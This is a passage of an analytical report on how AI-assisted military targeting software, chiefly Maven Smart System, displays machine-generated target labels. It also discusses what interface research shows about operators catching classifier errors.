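Maven Smart System is American military software that combines data from many sensors and helps users choose targets. It is mainly a targeting system rather than an air-defense console, but its display is among the better documented. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw yellow boxes around them. People can review and validate the labels. In public demonstrations, the user selects a target, compares available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike in the same interface.

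*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow, and both friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals in blue. It does not mention a confidence score. If users see only the outline, a doubtful detection looks the same as a certain one.

Maven's display has developed considerably since 2017. Lawfare describes an early demonstration that put a white dot on each object of interest, and writes that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. CSIS reports that in 2026 Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often users accepted a wrong label. Moving from detection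 to strike in one interface saves time but removes some of the pauses in which another person might have noticed a mistake.

### Which earlier findings carry over

Some findings about displays do not depend on how a computer classifies tracks. An altitude arrow or a drop line shows a measurement, so it should work equally well beside a learned label. For findings about classifications and advice, the evidence is thinner:

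| Earlier finding | Evidence with learned models |
|---|---|
| People use an aid better when they know how reliable it is | A small test with an image classifier supports this |
| Seeing the evidence helps people catch errors | Limited tests of heatmaps and similar explanations, with some poor results |
| Wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong status information | Assumed; the recent military experiments did not compare the two |
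| Reliability should appear beside the identity | Assumed |
| Dimming low-threat tracks speeds responses | Assumed; the Navy test used simple written rules |
| Hiding details until the user points at a track slows searches | Assumed for learned labels |

Researchers have begun to build tests of ways to display doubtful target identities. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a simulation in which a shared map shows these identities either as labels or as dots that reveal details when the user points at them.

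The larger gap is that researchers running military experiments often simulate the AI and decide in advance when it will be wrong. Kahn and colleagues made the advice wrong at random, but a trained classifier's errors may cluster. Suppose a classifier correctly labels about 99% of familiar aircraft but mislabels every example of a new drone. If these drones make up 5% of tracks, it is right about 94% of the time overall. A crew might see almost no errors for weeks, then face a raid of these drones in which every label is wrong.

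*From Transparency to Trust*, a proposal for doctoral research on object detection in defense, includes a closely related experiment that would vary the system's reliability and examine whether explanations help people trust it appropriately or lead them to rely on it too much.
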